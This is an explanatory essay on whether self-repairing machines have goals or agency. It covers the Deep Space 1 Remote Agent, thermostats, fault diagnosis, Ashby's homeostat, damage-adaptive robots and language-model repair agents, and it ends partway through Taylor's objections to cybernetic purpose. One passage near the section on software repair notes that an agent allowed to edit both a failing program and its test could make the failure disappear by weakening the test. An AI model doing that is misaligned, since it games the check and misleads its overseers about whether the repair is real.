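# Self-repairing machines, goal-directedness and agency

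## The question and the terms it uses

A self-repairing machine restores its own working order after part of it has failed. Engineers have built such machines for spacecraft and walking robots, and often describe them as systems that try to stay operational or look after their own health. Whether these descriptions are literally true depends on what it takes to have a goal, and on what more it takes to be an agent, meaning something that acts rather than something in which events merely happen. Cyberneticists (who study control and communication in animals and machines), philosophers of biology, philosophers of action and computer scientists have given conflicting answers.

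In May 1999 NASA handed control of its Deep Space 1 probe to a program called the Remote Agent. Engineers had planned four simulated failures that would appear real to the software (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, 1999). The last was a thruster stuck in the "off" position. The program detected the fault and switched to a different set of thrusters, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's news release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

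To detect faults, one module of the program tracked outgoing commands and incoming readings, and used a model of the spacecraft to deduce what condition it was in. Another module used the same model to recommend a recovery action. If no recovery worked, the program dropped its current plan and a planning module produced a new one. This happened in an earlier test, when the camera would not switch off. Rayman (1999), in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, the diary of the deputy mission manager, wrote that the program "tried several more times to turn it off". It then made a plan that allowed for the camera's extra power use.

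The episode can be described without the word "tried". The program sent a command, the readings showed the camera still on, the program sent the command again, and after some repetitions it replaced the plan. If "tried" is shorthand for that sequence, it is unobjectionable and implies nothing further. If it means more, it commits the speaker to claims that the sequence leaves open: that the program was aiming at an outcome, that the camera's staying on was a failure for the program and not only for the people in the control room, and that sending the command again was something the program did in the sense in which a person does things. Rayman reports that the high-level goals came from the operations team.

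"Wants to keep working" raises the same difficulty, and it is also unclear what "it" refers to in "it keeps itself working". In this experiment the software maintained the spacecraft, but people had to diagnose the software. Less than a day in, the ion engine failed to shut off on schedule, a fault nobody had planned, because two processes inside the program were each waiting for a signal from the other. The diagnostic module reasoned about the condition of the spacecraft, while this failure lay in the Remote Agent's own code. The data sent to Earth showed that the program was otherwise healthy, and engineers found the cause with the help of a list of possible reasons that the program supplied. They also wrote a patch, but the project's managers thought it too little tested and ran the remaining tests without it.

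### The thermostat and its loop

The standard example in this literature is a room thermostat. It shows *homeostasis*, which means keeping a variable within a range by compensating for disturbances. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word for living bodies, from the Greek for "similar" and "standing still". Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, points out that Cannon deliberately avoided the Greek for "same" because body temperature or blood pressure may vary within limits. Billman regards homeostasis as unique to living organisms, but other writers extend the term to machines. *Homeostasis as the Mechanism of Evolution* gives cruise control in a car as an example. This wider usage makes it possible to compare bodies with machines, but leaves open how similar they are.

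The thermostat achieves homeostasis by *negative feedback*, in which the measured gap between the actual state and a reference state drives a change that shrinks the gap. The reference state is the *set point*, for example 20 degrees on the dial. A thermometer measures the room's temperature, and the thermostat compares the reading with the set point. The difference is the error. If the room is too cold by more than a small margin, the thermostat switches the heater on. The room warms, the error shrinks, and the heater goes off again. This is a feedback loop because the heater changes the temperature that controls it. The feedback is "negative" because the correction opposes the error. A circuit that increased the heating as the room warmed would also be a feedback loop, but it would drive the temperature further and further from its starting point.

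If someone opens a window in winter, the thermostat has no sensor on the window and responds only once the room has cooled. Billman contrasts this with *feedforward* control, in which a sensor on the window would start the furnace before the temperature changed. Feedback does not need information about the disturbance itself, as feedforward does, which is why a device as crude as a thermostat can correct for draughts, cold nights and open doors.

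A thermostat's set point is visible on its dial, but bodies have no dial, and some physiologists doubt that they always have set points. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* questions whether blood calcium and blood glucose, two textbook examples, have them. *Linking the Extended Autonomic System with the Homeostat Theory* goes further, treating the body's supposed thermostats and "glucostats" as metaphors and describing homeostasis in systems biology as "more of an outcome than a goal". A steady variable is therefore weak evidence that anything inside the system specifies its steady value.

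### Repair, function, goal and agency

An ordinary thermostat regulates a room's temperature but does not maintain itself. If its thermometer jams at 25 degrees, the heater stays off while the room freezes, and nothing in the loop detects the fault. A machine needs further abilities to deal with such a fault. *Fault detection* is finding that behaviour differs from what is expected, and *diagnosis* is finding which component explains the difference. The Remote Agent did both in another of the simulated failures, when it correctly identified the fault as being in a sensor rather than in the device the sensor monitored.

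*Self-repair* is the restoration of a system's structure or working order by its own processes. It does not always require a diagnosis. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra, 2025) describes an algorithm that diagnoses damage to a six-legged robot by comparing the recorded motion of its body with simulations of robots that lack various legs or parts of legs, and picking the closest match. The robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) walks again without identifying what broke. When it detects a drop in performance, it tests one gait after another, guided by predictions made before the damage, until one works well enough.

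Self-repair does not always mend the broken part. Farghdani and Chhabra (2025), in *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots*, sort robot recovery into healing, replacement and reconfiguration. Self-healing materials repair their own damage. Replacement brings in a substitute, which in some systems is a whole second robot. Reconfiguration changes how the machine uses its remaining parts, so a robot that adopts a new gait after losing a leg is still missing the leg. Deep Space 1 got around its thruster failure by reconfiguration, which restored the spacecraft's working order but not its structure.

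Calling a thruster "failed" holds it to a standard. Here, a part or system's *function* is what it is supposed to do, so failing to do it counts as malfunction. A heater's function is to warm the room. Heaters also hum, but a heater that doesn't hum isn't faulty, because humming isn't its function. A physical description can cover the closed valve of a broken thruster as completely as an open valve, but nothing in that description makes either state wrong. Theories of function disagree about whether the standard comes from a designer, from natural selection or from what the part contributes to a larger whole.

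A *goal* is, at least, an end state towards which behaviour tends. That is not enough, since a marble released in a bowl also settles at the bottom. *Goal-directedness*, an entry by Heylighen and Joslyn in Principia Cybernetica Web, adds that a goal-directed system must intervene to reach and keep a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium, whereas the marble returns to its resting place without effort. A heated room in January meets that condition, because it would go cold if the heater stopped. A hammer has a function but no goal, because it has no behaviour of its own that tends towards anything. An organism may have goals but no function. Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, argues that an organism's parts have functions but the organism as a whole has none, because it does not exist for the good of anything else.

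*Agency* is the capacity to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a very broad usage in which anything that causes a change in something else is an agent, including a thermostat. Recent philosophy has mostly used the word more narrowly, for the capacity for intentional action, which is closely tied to acting for reasons. The usual theory explains such action by the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions, which few people would attribute to a thermostat. The dispute about machines concerns cases between these two usages, for which some philosophers have proposed a "minimal agency" that needs no mental representations.

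### From repair to agency in three steps

With these terms in hand, the reasoning that leads from self-repair to agency can be written out:

1. The machine detects departures from a certain state and restores that state.
2. Whatever does that has the state as its goal.
3. Whatever has a goal is an agent.

If all three statements are true, the machine is an agent. Engineering evidence is relevant to statement (1), and the Remote Agent's flight record supports it for the range of faults tested. The other two statements are general claims about goals and agents, which no test flight could establish. Either could be false even if the other were true, so the argument could fail at either one.

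Someone who rejects (2) may hold that a restored state is only an outcome, as the systems biologists do with homeostasis, and may still agree that anything with a real goal would be an agent. The opposite combination is common in recent work. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, allow for goal-directed systems that are not agents. For them, a system is goal-directed if it maintains the conditions on which its viability depends, and agency begins when it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures. They add that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, so restoration is too permissive a test of agency. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, place the source of goal-directed behaviour in spatial fields outside the thing that behaves, and treat agency as a matter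 of degree that depends on how much layered structure of this kind lies inside it.

Computer scientists have their own reasons for denying (3). Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, observes that feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour once a target is active, but not how one target among several comes to matter. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in artificial intelligence count thermostats as agents, but reserves the word for systems that model the world, compare the consequences of alternative actions and select the best action. The test in *Discovering Agents* (2022) is whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different consequences. A thermostat already on the wall would not adapt to a change in the heater, so it is not an agent. But designers who knew of the change would have built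 a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

### Three senses of "has a goal"

The argument can also fail even if neither general claim is plainly false, because "has a goal" is ambiguous. It may mean that the machine *behaves as if directed*, moving towards an end state and correcting for disturbances on the way. A working thermostat does this, and we can tell by watching it, without knowing who made it or why.

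The phrase may instead mean that the machine *serves someone's purpose*. The thermostat is there because the householder wants a warm room. Nicholson calls this extrinsic purposiveness, because the end lies outside the machine, with its maker or user. A machine can have a purpose in this sense without directed behaviour. A broken thermostat no longer corrects anything, but it is still a device for keeping rooms warm, which is why the householder calls it broken.

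On the most demanding reading, *the purpose is the machine's own*. Nicholson attributes this intrinsic purposiveness to organisms, which act on their own behalf and to maintain their own organisation. He denies it to machines, partly because a machine depends on an outside agent to determine when its defective components need repair or replacement, and to carry out the work. This reason applies less fully to self-repairing machines, because some of the determining and some of the repair happen inside the machine. That does not settle whether self-repair gives the machine an end of its own or only makes it better at serving its operators' ends.

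Statement (2) is easiest to accept if "goal" means directed behaviour, and statement (3) is easiest to accept if it means a purpose of the machine's own. Accepting both statements on these readings does not yet give someone a reason to think that the machine is an agent, because "goal" means something different in each.

### The main answers

Some of the disagreement in the literature comes from writers using the same terms in different senses, and some of it is real. On the cybernetic view, feedback is enough for a system to have goals. This view goes back to a 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, which defined purpose in terms of error correction. Others hold that only selection or design gives a thing a purpose, and *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) describes control systems this way, as having goals fixed by a designer or an adaptive process. For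 Nicholson and other defenders of intrinsic purposiveness, only systems that maintain themselves have ends of their own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats talk of goals as a way of predicting behaviour, justified where the predictions succeed. *Agents and Devices* (2018) explains that the thermostat is a borderline case on this view because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "make sure the temperature is close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of what it does.

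## How machines detect, diagnose and repair their own faults

The thermostat fits too many of these accounts to decide between them. Self-repairing machines are a better test because they differ in what they sense, what they compare the readings with, what they can change in response, and what their designers settled in advance. *An overview of self-engineering systems* (Brooks and Roy, 2021) distinguishes systems with control from systems without it. In a system with control, a loss of function triggers a response, and the system checks whether the response is needed and whether it worked. In a system without control, the damage triggers the response directly, with no planning or checking.

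### Materials that heal without sensing

Self-healing materials have no control in this sense. In 2001 Scott White and colleagues described a plastic composite containing microscopic capsules of liquid. A crack breaks the capsules in its path, and the liquid seeps into the crack, meets a catalyst embedded in the plastic, hardens and bonds the two faces together. Brooks and Roy found that the number of papers with "self-healing" in their titles grew from tens to hundreds a year after this work, and such materials are now a large research field.

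Ancient Roman concrete can seal its own cracks because it contains lumps of lime. Water entering a crack dissolves calcium from the lime, and the calcium then crystallises in the crack as calcium carbonate. It is uncertain whether the builders intended this.

Neither material has a sensor or a reference state. The maker's choice of ingredients determines everything that can happen, and only the crack changes. The liquid stops flowing when the capsules are empty or the resin has set, whether or not the crack has closed, so there is no negative feedback. Empty capsules do not refill, so a second crack in the same place may stay open.

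### Majority voting

*Triple redundancy* gives a machine three copies of a component, usually a computer or a sensor, and a voter that passes on whatever value at least two of them produce. Suppose three computers calculate an aircraft's rudder angle, and two give 4 degrees while the third gives 31. The voter sends 4 degrees to the rudder. The machine has found a fault, traced it to one computer and kept working, without a model of what the angle should be.

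If each copy works with probability R, and the copies fail independently, then at least two of them work with probability

R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

If three computers each have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a flight, the chance of a correct majority is 97.2 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, three computers are no more reliable than one, and below 50 per cent they are less reliable.

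The formula assumes a perfect voter and independent failures. Three computers running the same program have the same bugs, and if two copies fail in the same way, the voter discards the only correct value because it can only compare the copies with one another. The designers choose the number of copies, how close two values must be to count as equal, and the majority rule. The machine can change only which output gets through and, in some designs, whether a disagreeing copy stays connected. Voting is decades old and still common in flight computers and spacecraft electronics.

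Brooks and Roy describe a "self-maintenance" photocopier, on sale from 1994, that combined redundancy with reconfiguration to preserve its functions when something failed or wore out. Its control system adapted, but the machine did not physically repair its parts.

### Comparing readings with a model

A machine without spare copies can compare its behaviour with a model instead. The model receives the same commands as the machine and calculates what the sensors should read. The difference between the actual reading y and the predicted reading ŷ is the *residual*, r = y − ŷ. A simple detector raises an alarm when the size of r exceeds a threshold.

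Such a detector could catch a jammed thermometer, which an ordinary thermostat cannot detect. Suppose the thermometer sticks at 25 degrees on a winter night. The thermostat keeps the heater off because 25 is above the set point. A model that accounts for the heater and the weather predicts that the room will cool to 22 degrees after an hour. The thermometer still reads 25, so the residual is 3 degrees, and a detector with a threshold of 1 degree raises the alarm.

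A low threshold lets sensor noise and flaws in the model cause false alarms, while a high one makes the detector miss small faults and find large ones late. Engineers usually choose the threshold by observing the residual while the machine is healthy. Some detectors also add up residuals over time to catch a slow drift that is too small to cross the threshold at any single moment.

An open window would also set off this detector, even with nothing in the machine broken, because the room would cool faster than the model predicts. The alarm shows a mismatch between the reading and the model, but what else it represents is a separate question. In the JPL release, Rayman compares the problem to a car's engine warning light, which can come on because of a fault in the engine or in the sensor.

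The designers supply the model and the threshold, and the detector controls only the alarm. Residual checks are still a basic method of fault detection. Many newer ones use a model learned from the machine's past readings instead of the physics equations used in older ones.

### Working out which part is broken

To get from an alarm to a broken part, a program needs a model of the machine's components and connections. The standard illustration is a circuit of three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2, which de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, used to explain their diagnostic program. With the chosen inputs, a healthy circuit calculates:

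- M1: X = 3 × 2 = 6
- M2: Y = 2 × 3 = 6
- M3: Z = 2 × 3 = 6
- A1: F = X + Y = 12
- A2: G = Y + Z = 12

The measured values are F = 10 and G = 12. If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, F would be 12, so at least one of them is faulty. A set of components that cannot all be working is called a *conflict*, so {M1, M2, A1} is a conflict.

The other output, G, has its expected value but is still informative. If M1 and A1 work, X is 6, and since F is 10, Y must be 4. If M3 and A2 also work, G should be 4 + 6 = 10. It is 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is also a conflict.

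A diagnosis has to include at least one component from every conflict, because otherwise it would leave a conflict made up entirely of working parts. A1 belongs to both conflicts, so a fault in A1 alone would explain the measurements, and the same is true of M1. M2 belongs to {M1, M2, A1} but not to {M1, M3, A1, A2}. It can therefore explain the measurements only in combination with another faulty part, such as M3 or A2. The minimal diagnoses, which stop working as explanations if any component is dropped, are:

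- {A1}
- {M1}
- {M2, M3}
- {M2, A2}

In {M2, M3}, for example, M2 produces 4 and M3 produces 8, and the two errors cancel out at G.

Five components allow 32 combinations of working and broken parts. The program does not need to list them all, because any set that contains a minimal diagnosis is also a possible diagnosis. To narrow down the four minimal diagnoses, it uses each component's probability of failure to pick the measurement expected to leave the least uncertainty, which here is X. If X is 4, M1 is broken, and no other fault is needed to explain the outputs. If X is 6, a fault in M1 alone cannot explain them, and a fault in A1 becomes the simplest explanation.

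Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, put this reasoning into a general logical form. A system description, SD, states how each component c behaves if it is not abnormal, written ¬AB(c). OBS is the set of observations. Something is wrong if SD and OBS contradict the assumption that every component is normal. A diagnosis is a minimal set Δ of components such that

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c is a component not in Δ}

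is consistent. In other words, it withdraws just enough assumptions of normality to remove the contradiction. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the *minimal hitting sets* of the conflicts, meaning the minimal sets that share a member with every conflict. The published algorithm could miss some diagnoses, and Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later corrected it. No algorithm can handle every system that first-order logic can describe, but for circuits like this one the calculation is always possible.

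A description of a working multiplier is enough to diagnose a broken one, so nobody has to list the ways it can break. Reiter contrasts this with programs such as MYCIN, which encoded medical experts' rules of thumb. The method therefore depends entirely on the description. De Kleer and Williams point out that the same reasoning serves both a person troubleshooting a circuit, who presumes that the model is right and blames the device, and a scientist forming a theory, who presumes that the object is right and revises the model. Their program does not work out whether the model or the device is wrong, because people who use it for troubleshooting have already decided that the circuit is at fault. De Kleer and Williams also assume that components do not change their behaviour over time, which rules out intermittent faults.

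The mathematics is still used, including outside hardware. *FastDiagP* (2023) applies it to a customer's requirements that contradict a knowledge base, treating the requirements as components. In its example, four requirements form two conflicting pairs, and each minimal diagnosis contains one requirement to give up from each pair. Both applications only list what may need to change, and replacing a multiplier or changing an order is a separate step.

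### Adjusting the controller

A machine can sometimes recover without identifying the fault. *Adaptive control* changes the controller's own parameters in response to its performance. In one classic form, the controller compares the machine's output y with the output yₘ of a reference model, which specifies how the designers want the machine to respond. The error is e = y − yₘ, and the rule for changing a parameter θ is

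dθ/dt = −γ e ∂e/∂θ.

The left-hand side is the rate at which θ changes. The sensitivity, ∂e/∂θ, is how much the error would change if θ rose slightly. If the error is positive and raising θ would increase it, the product of error and sensitivity is positive, and the minus sign makes θ fall. The positive number γ, called the adaptation gain, sets the speed of adjustment. The rule comes from treating ½e² as the quantity to reduce. Its slope with respect to θ is e ∂e/∂θ, so θ always moves in the direction that lowers ½e². Neural network training uses the same principle, called gradient descent.

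Suppose a motor turns at speed kθ, where k is its strength and θ is the controller's amplification. The reference model's speed is 2. With k = 2 and θ = 1, the error is zero. Damage then halves k to 1, so the speed falls to 1 and the error becomes −1. The sensitivity is k, which is now 1, so dθ/dt = γ and θ rises. It stops at θ = 2, where the speed is back to 2 even though the motor is still at half strength.

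A real controller usually lacks the exact value of k, and its designers may give it only an estimate or just the sign. If someone reconnected the motor backwards, so that k = −1, the speed at θ = 1 would be −1 and the error −3. A controller designed for a positive k would then raise θ and drive the motor faster in the wrong direction.

The designers fix the reference model, the list of adjustable parameters, the gain and the assumed direction of each parameter's effect. Engineers call this adjustment rule the MIT rule because it came from aircraft research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1960. It gives no general guarantee of stability, and a large gain γ can make the system oscillate or diverge. Designers of adaptive controllers now usually derive the adjustment rule from a proof of stability.

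### The homeostat

In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the *homeostat*, a machine that could recover from reversed connections. The machine, which Ashby (1952) described in *Design for a Brain*, had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to its magnet's deviation from the central position. The current pushed on their magnets, whose movements affected the first magnet in turn. Depending on the strength and polarity of the connections, the magnets either returned to the centre after a push or swung away from it faster and faster.

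Each unit also had a rotating switch with 25 positions. Each position gave the connections different values, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the switch moved to its next position. It kept stepping at regular intervals until the magnet came back, with no mechanism for favouring better settings.

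In one test Ashby connected a single unit to itself and reversed the polarity of the connection by hand. The magnet swung away from the centre, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to be stable. When Ashby reversed the polarity again, three settings failed before the fourth brought the magnet back to the centre. In a test with two connected units, Ashby reversed the first unit's effect on the second. The switch then moved to a setting that reversed the second unit's effect on the first, which cancelled the change.

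Ashby also tested the homeostat with complications that nobody had thought of while building it. In one test, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The system became unstable, and the switches stepped until it was stable again. When Ashby removed the fibre, the system became unstable once more, because the new setting worked only with the fibre in place. Ashby wrote that the setting "took notice of" the constraint, and he put the quotation marks around the phrase himself.

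In another experiment Ashby acted as a trainer. He moved unit 1, and if unit 2 did not move in the opposite direction, he pushed unit 3 to an extreme position, which set off the switches. After two such punishments the units gave the required response and kept giving it. The homeostat had settled into a pattern that Ashby chose, although no part of the machine contained a description of that pattern.

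Ashby called this property *ultrastability*. An ordinary stable system responds to disturbances in one fixed way, while an ultrastable system discards ways of responding that take it out of range and keeps one that does not. Ashby illustrated the difference with an automatic pilot. If someone connects the wing flaps that control roll the wrong way round, an ordinary autopilot makes every roll worse until the aircraft is lost. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but once the deviation triggered its switches, it would change settings until one levelled the aircraft.

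An animal can live only if certain quantities, which Ashby called *essential variables*, stay within limits. In the homeostat, the essential variables are the angles of the magnets, though a magnet at 60 degrees does the machine no harm. Ashby fixed the 45-degree limit and the stock of settings, and the switches selected among the settings. He considered this an advantage. He estimated that stabilising an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables requires adjusting at least a thousand parameters correctly, while an ultrastable system requires specifying only about six things.

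The method is very slow when stable settings are rare, because a random search needs 1/p attempts on average if a fraction p of the settings is stable. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated the device in a moving robot and reported that adding units increases the time required. The homeostat is now a historical machine, but Ashby's idea of a loop that changes the settings of another loop is still current.

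### Diagnosis and recovery on Deep Space 1

Random resetting does no damage on a laboratory bench, but on a spacecraft a bad setting could end the mission. The Remote Agent used a model to select its responses. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) explains that its diagnostic module, Livingstone, assigned each component a *mode*, such as on, off or stuck. A combination of modes was a possible state of the spacecraft only if the models of those modes were consistent with the sensor readings. Livingstone thus applied the reasoning used for the multiplier circuit to a system that changes over time and can act on the result.

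When the program detected that an electronics unit had failed, it reactivated the unit, much as a person restarts a frozen computer, according to JPL. Unlike the stuck thruster, the unit came back into service. When the program had to abandon a plan, it would put the spacecraft into a safe state until a new plan was ready.

Bernard and colleagues define a goal as a state that the controlled system must stay in for a specified length of time, such as keeping a device on from time x to time y. If the program detected that the device was off during that period, it would issue the commands to turn it back on. The operators' goals were broader, such as running the engine for at most twelve hours, and the planning module broke them down into detailed tasks.

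A single command from the ground, or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could disable the Remote Agent completely. Bernard and colleagues regard its autonomous behaviour as not qualitatively different from that of conventional fault protection, because both issue commands based on the spacecraft's current state. They stress that a conventional program follows responses that programmers have written out, while the Remote Agent used general-purpose reasoning to work out a response from its model.

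The model did not cover one event in the final test. When the program began to start the ion engine, some supporting software failed to confirm that the engine had changed state. Nayak and colleagues report that the program stopped the start-up, which was correct given its information, but that its record of the spacecraft then no longer matched the spacecraft's actual state. The mismatch turned out to be harmless.

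NASA later tested a more powerful version of Livingstone on simulated faults aboard the Earth Observing-1 satellite, as *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* reports. Most spacecraft still lack such software and respond to a serious fault by entering a safe mode and waiting for instructions.

### Robots that walk again after damage

In 2006 researchers at Cornell University described a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. It made a random movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 models of itself that might explain the readings. It then searched for the movement on which the models' predictions disagreed most, and performed it. The result fitted some models better than others, and the robot repeated the process with improved ones. After 16 movements it used the best model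 to work out in simulation how to walk.

The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. Starting from its existing model, the robot repeated the procedure, found that the leg was shorter and generated a new gait. In a comparison across 30 runs, with the same number of movements and a similar amount of computing, it identified its structure correctly more often when it chose informative movements than when it moved at random. The designers had limited the possible bodies to flat arrangements of eight limbs and, after damage, allowed only the lengths of the limbs to change. They had also chosen forward travel as the behaviour to restore.

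The six-legged robot of Cully and colleagues does not diagnose its faults, but it requires more preparation. The researchers described each gait by six numbers, the proportion of time each leg spends on the ground. Before the robot was used, an algorithm simulated millions of behaviours and stored the fastest gait it found for each pattern of leg use. This produced a map of about 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed.

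After damage, the robot uses a depth camera to estimate its walking speed. It tests a promising gait and replaces the predicted speed with the measured one. It also adjusts the predictions for similar gaits, lowering them if the tested gait was slower than predicted. The algorithm chooses the next gait to test by considering both predicted speed and uncertainty, since a gait unlike any tested so far may be faster than predicted. The search ends when a measured speed exceeds 90 per cent of the highest speed that the map still predicts.

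Cully and colleagues compared the resulting gaits with a standard hand-designed one. The speeds, in metres per second, are medians for the adapted gaits:

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
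| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, adaptation took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. The same method enabled a robotic arm with stuck or misaligned joints to reach a bin, usually in under 30 seconds. The map accounts for most of the success, since a standard search directly over the 36 numbers that control the robot's joints found no working gait. The designers chose the map's dimensions and made speed the measure of performance, so a robot that finds a new gait after losing two legs is still scored by their criterion.

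Farghdani and Chhabra continued the search-based approach in 2025 with an evolutionary search that restores straight walking to a six-legged robot after it loses one or two legs. Much current work, however, does the trial and error before deployment. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network controls a simulated robot, and training adjusts the network to earn more reward. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) trained a network in this way for a 68-kilogram four-legged robot that may suddenly lose all power in a joint. The network sets the joint positions and the step frequency. Tests covered uneven ground in simulation and flat ground with the real robot. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) covers conditions ranging from normal trotting to damage so severe that the robot has to drag its body. If one leg fails, the robot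 earns more reward for shifting its weight towards the legs that still work.

Such a network can respond at once because it does not have to search after damage occurs. But its designers have to decide which kinds of damage to include in training. *FT-WBC* (2026), which extends fault tolerance to legged robots with arms, describes earlier methods as covering increasingly broad ranges of *predefined* faults. Cully and colleagues had wanted to avoid this dependence on anticipated damage, although their robot also needed thousands of gaits prepared in advance.

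None of these robots replaces its lost leg. *Concepts of Self-maintaining Robots and Their Design* (2021) proposes teams of modular robots that would diagnose and replace faulty modules in places where people cannot easily do the work, such as radioactive waste sites.

### Software that repairs software

In 2001 IBM warned that software systems were becoming too complex for people to manage, and proposed *autonomic computing*, named after the autonomic nervous system. Brooks and Roy describe the four-stage control loop that grew out of this proposal: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Suppose the operators of a website require pages to load within half a second. The software monitors loading times and detects a rise to two seconds. It analyses the delay and traces it to a crashed server. It then plans to move the traffic to a spare server, carries out the plan and goes on monitoring. In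 such a system the operators set the requirement, and the engineers decide which remedies are available.

In 2025 and 2026 developers used language-model agents for more and more of this loop. In such an agent, a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command, and receives the result. To repair a failing service, an agent can read the error logs, form a hypothesis about the cause, edit the code and test the new version. It can write a correction that no engineer foresaw instead of choosing one from a prepared list. The people who deploy it still decide which systems it may change and what counts as a successful repair.

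Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, analyse language-model agents with the concepts of cybernetics. They write the agent's loop as

cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ, aₜ, oₜ),

where c is the text the model is working from, a is the action it selects and o is the result that comes back. The loop can fail even if the result contains the right information. A model may produce its previous plan again without taking account of the error message it has just received, a failure that Wang and colleagues call feedback blindness. Developers counter this with a *harness*, which is software around the model that captures each result and puts it back into the text in a form the model has to deal with. In long tasks the original instruction can also lose its influence as other material accumulates, so some designs insert it again at intervals.

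Wang and colleagues also recommend that an agent monitor its own reasoning, for example by detecting that it has issued the same kind of action many times in a row. Monitoring the system it repairs would not remove such a fault, because the fault is in the agent. Similarly, when the Remote Agent deadlocked, the spacecraft was healthy but the program controlling it was stuck.

Wang and colleagues also borrow ultrastability, but they add a way to revise the goal. A fast loop keeps the agent within an acceptable range, and a slow loop revises the range itself if the agent keeps leaving it. In the homeostat, the switches changed the connections between the units, while the limit stayed at 45 degrees. The difference matters for a software agent because, if a program keeps failing a test, an agent with permission to edit both can remove the failure by correcting the program or by weakening the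 test. One of the forms of goal revision that Wang and colleagues suggest is to refer the matter to a human overseer.

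## Whether correcting an error is pursuing a goal

The homeostat, the adaptive controller and the Remote Agent all respond to a gap between a system's actual state and a reference state. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a founding text of cybernetics, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that a machine that steers by such a gap behaves purposefully in the same sense as an animal does. If they were right, a machine that detects departures from a state and restores it has that state as its goal, almost by definition.

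### The 1943 definition

Rosenblueth and his co-authors considered only a thing's output, the changes it produces in its surroundings, and its input, the outside events that change it. They deliberately left out its internal structure. They defined *behaviour* as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings.

Behaviour is *active* if the thing itself supplies the energy for its output, even if it took in that energy earlier. A thrown stone behaves passively because the thrower supplied the energy. A soaring bird also behaves passively because it only controls energy that stays outside it, in the moving air. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is an end state in which the thing has a "definite correlation", in time or space, with another object or an event.

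This definition excludes many machines. A clock is made for a purpose, but its hands move in an orderly way towards no particular final condition. A gun may serve a purpose, but hitting a target is not part of how it works, since someone can just as well fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism fits the definition because it steers itself to the ship. Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines "intrinsically purposeful", meaning that the steering is part of the machine's performance. This claim about directed behaviour is much weaker than Nicholson's claim that organisms have purposes of their own.

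Some purposeful behaviour is not corrected once it has begun. A frog, for example, strikes at a fly too fast for its eyes to guide the movement. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that signals from the goal keep modifying, making it a synonym for control by negative feedback. In a feedback loop, the present error changes the movement. This avoids the long-standing philosophical objection that teleology seemed to require a future state to cause present events.

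The paper also used feedback to explain how purposeful movement breaks down. If a light-following machine overcorrects each time it turns, its swings grow until it misses the light. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, show a similar pattern. They can sit still, but when they carry a glass of water to the mouth, their hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Rosenblueth and his co-authors suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in such movements.

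Self-repair fits their definition of a goal badly, because the definition requires a relation to a second object, such as a torpedo's to a ship. A robot that recovers its gait, or a spacecraft that revives an electronics unit, restores a state of its own. Some repairs would not even count as behaviour, which they limit to changes detectable from outside. When a voter masks a dead computer, for example, the rudder receives the same command as before.

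Near the end, the paper changes its wording and describes the error as the difference between the thing's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", without mentioning another object. Self-repair fits this version. But an observer could identify the torpedo's goal by seeing the ship it was chasing. Without a second object, the observer sees only that the machine keeps returning to a state, which a pendulum also does.

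### Taylor's objections and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), objected to nearly every term in the definition. If behaviour is any change with respect to surroundings, then a motionless object is behaving whenever other things move around it. "Correlation" was undefined, so Taylor took it in its ordinary sense of standing in some mutual relation.

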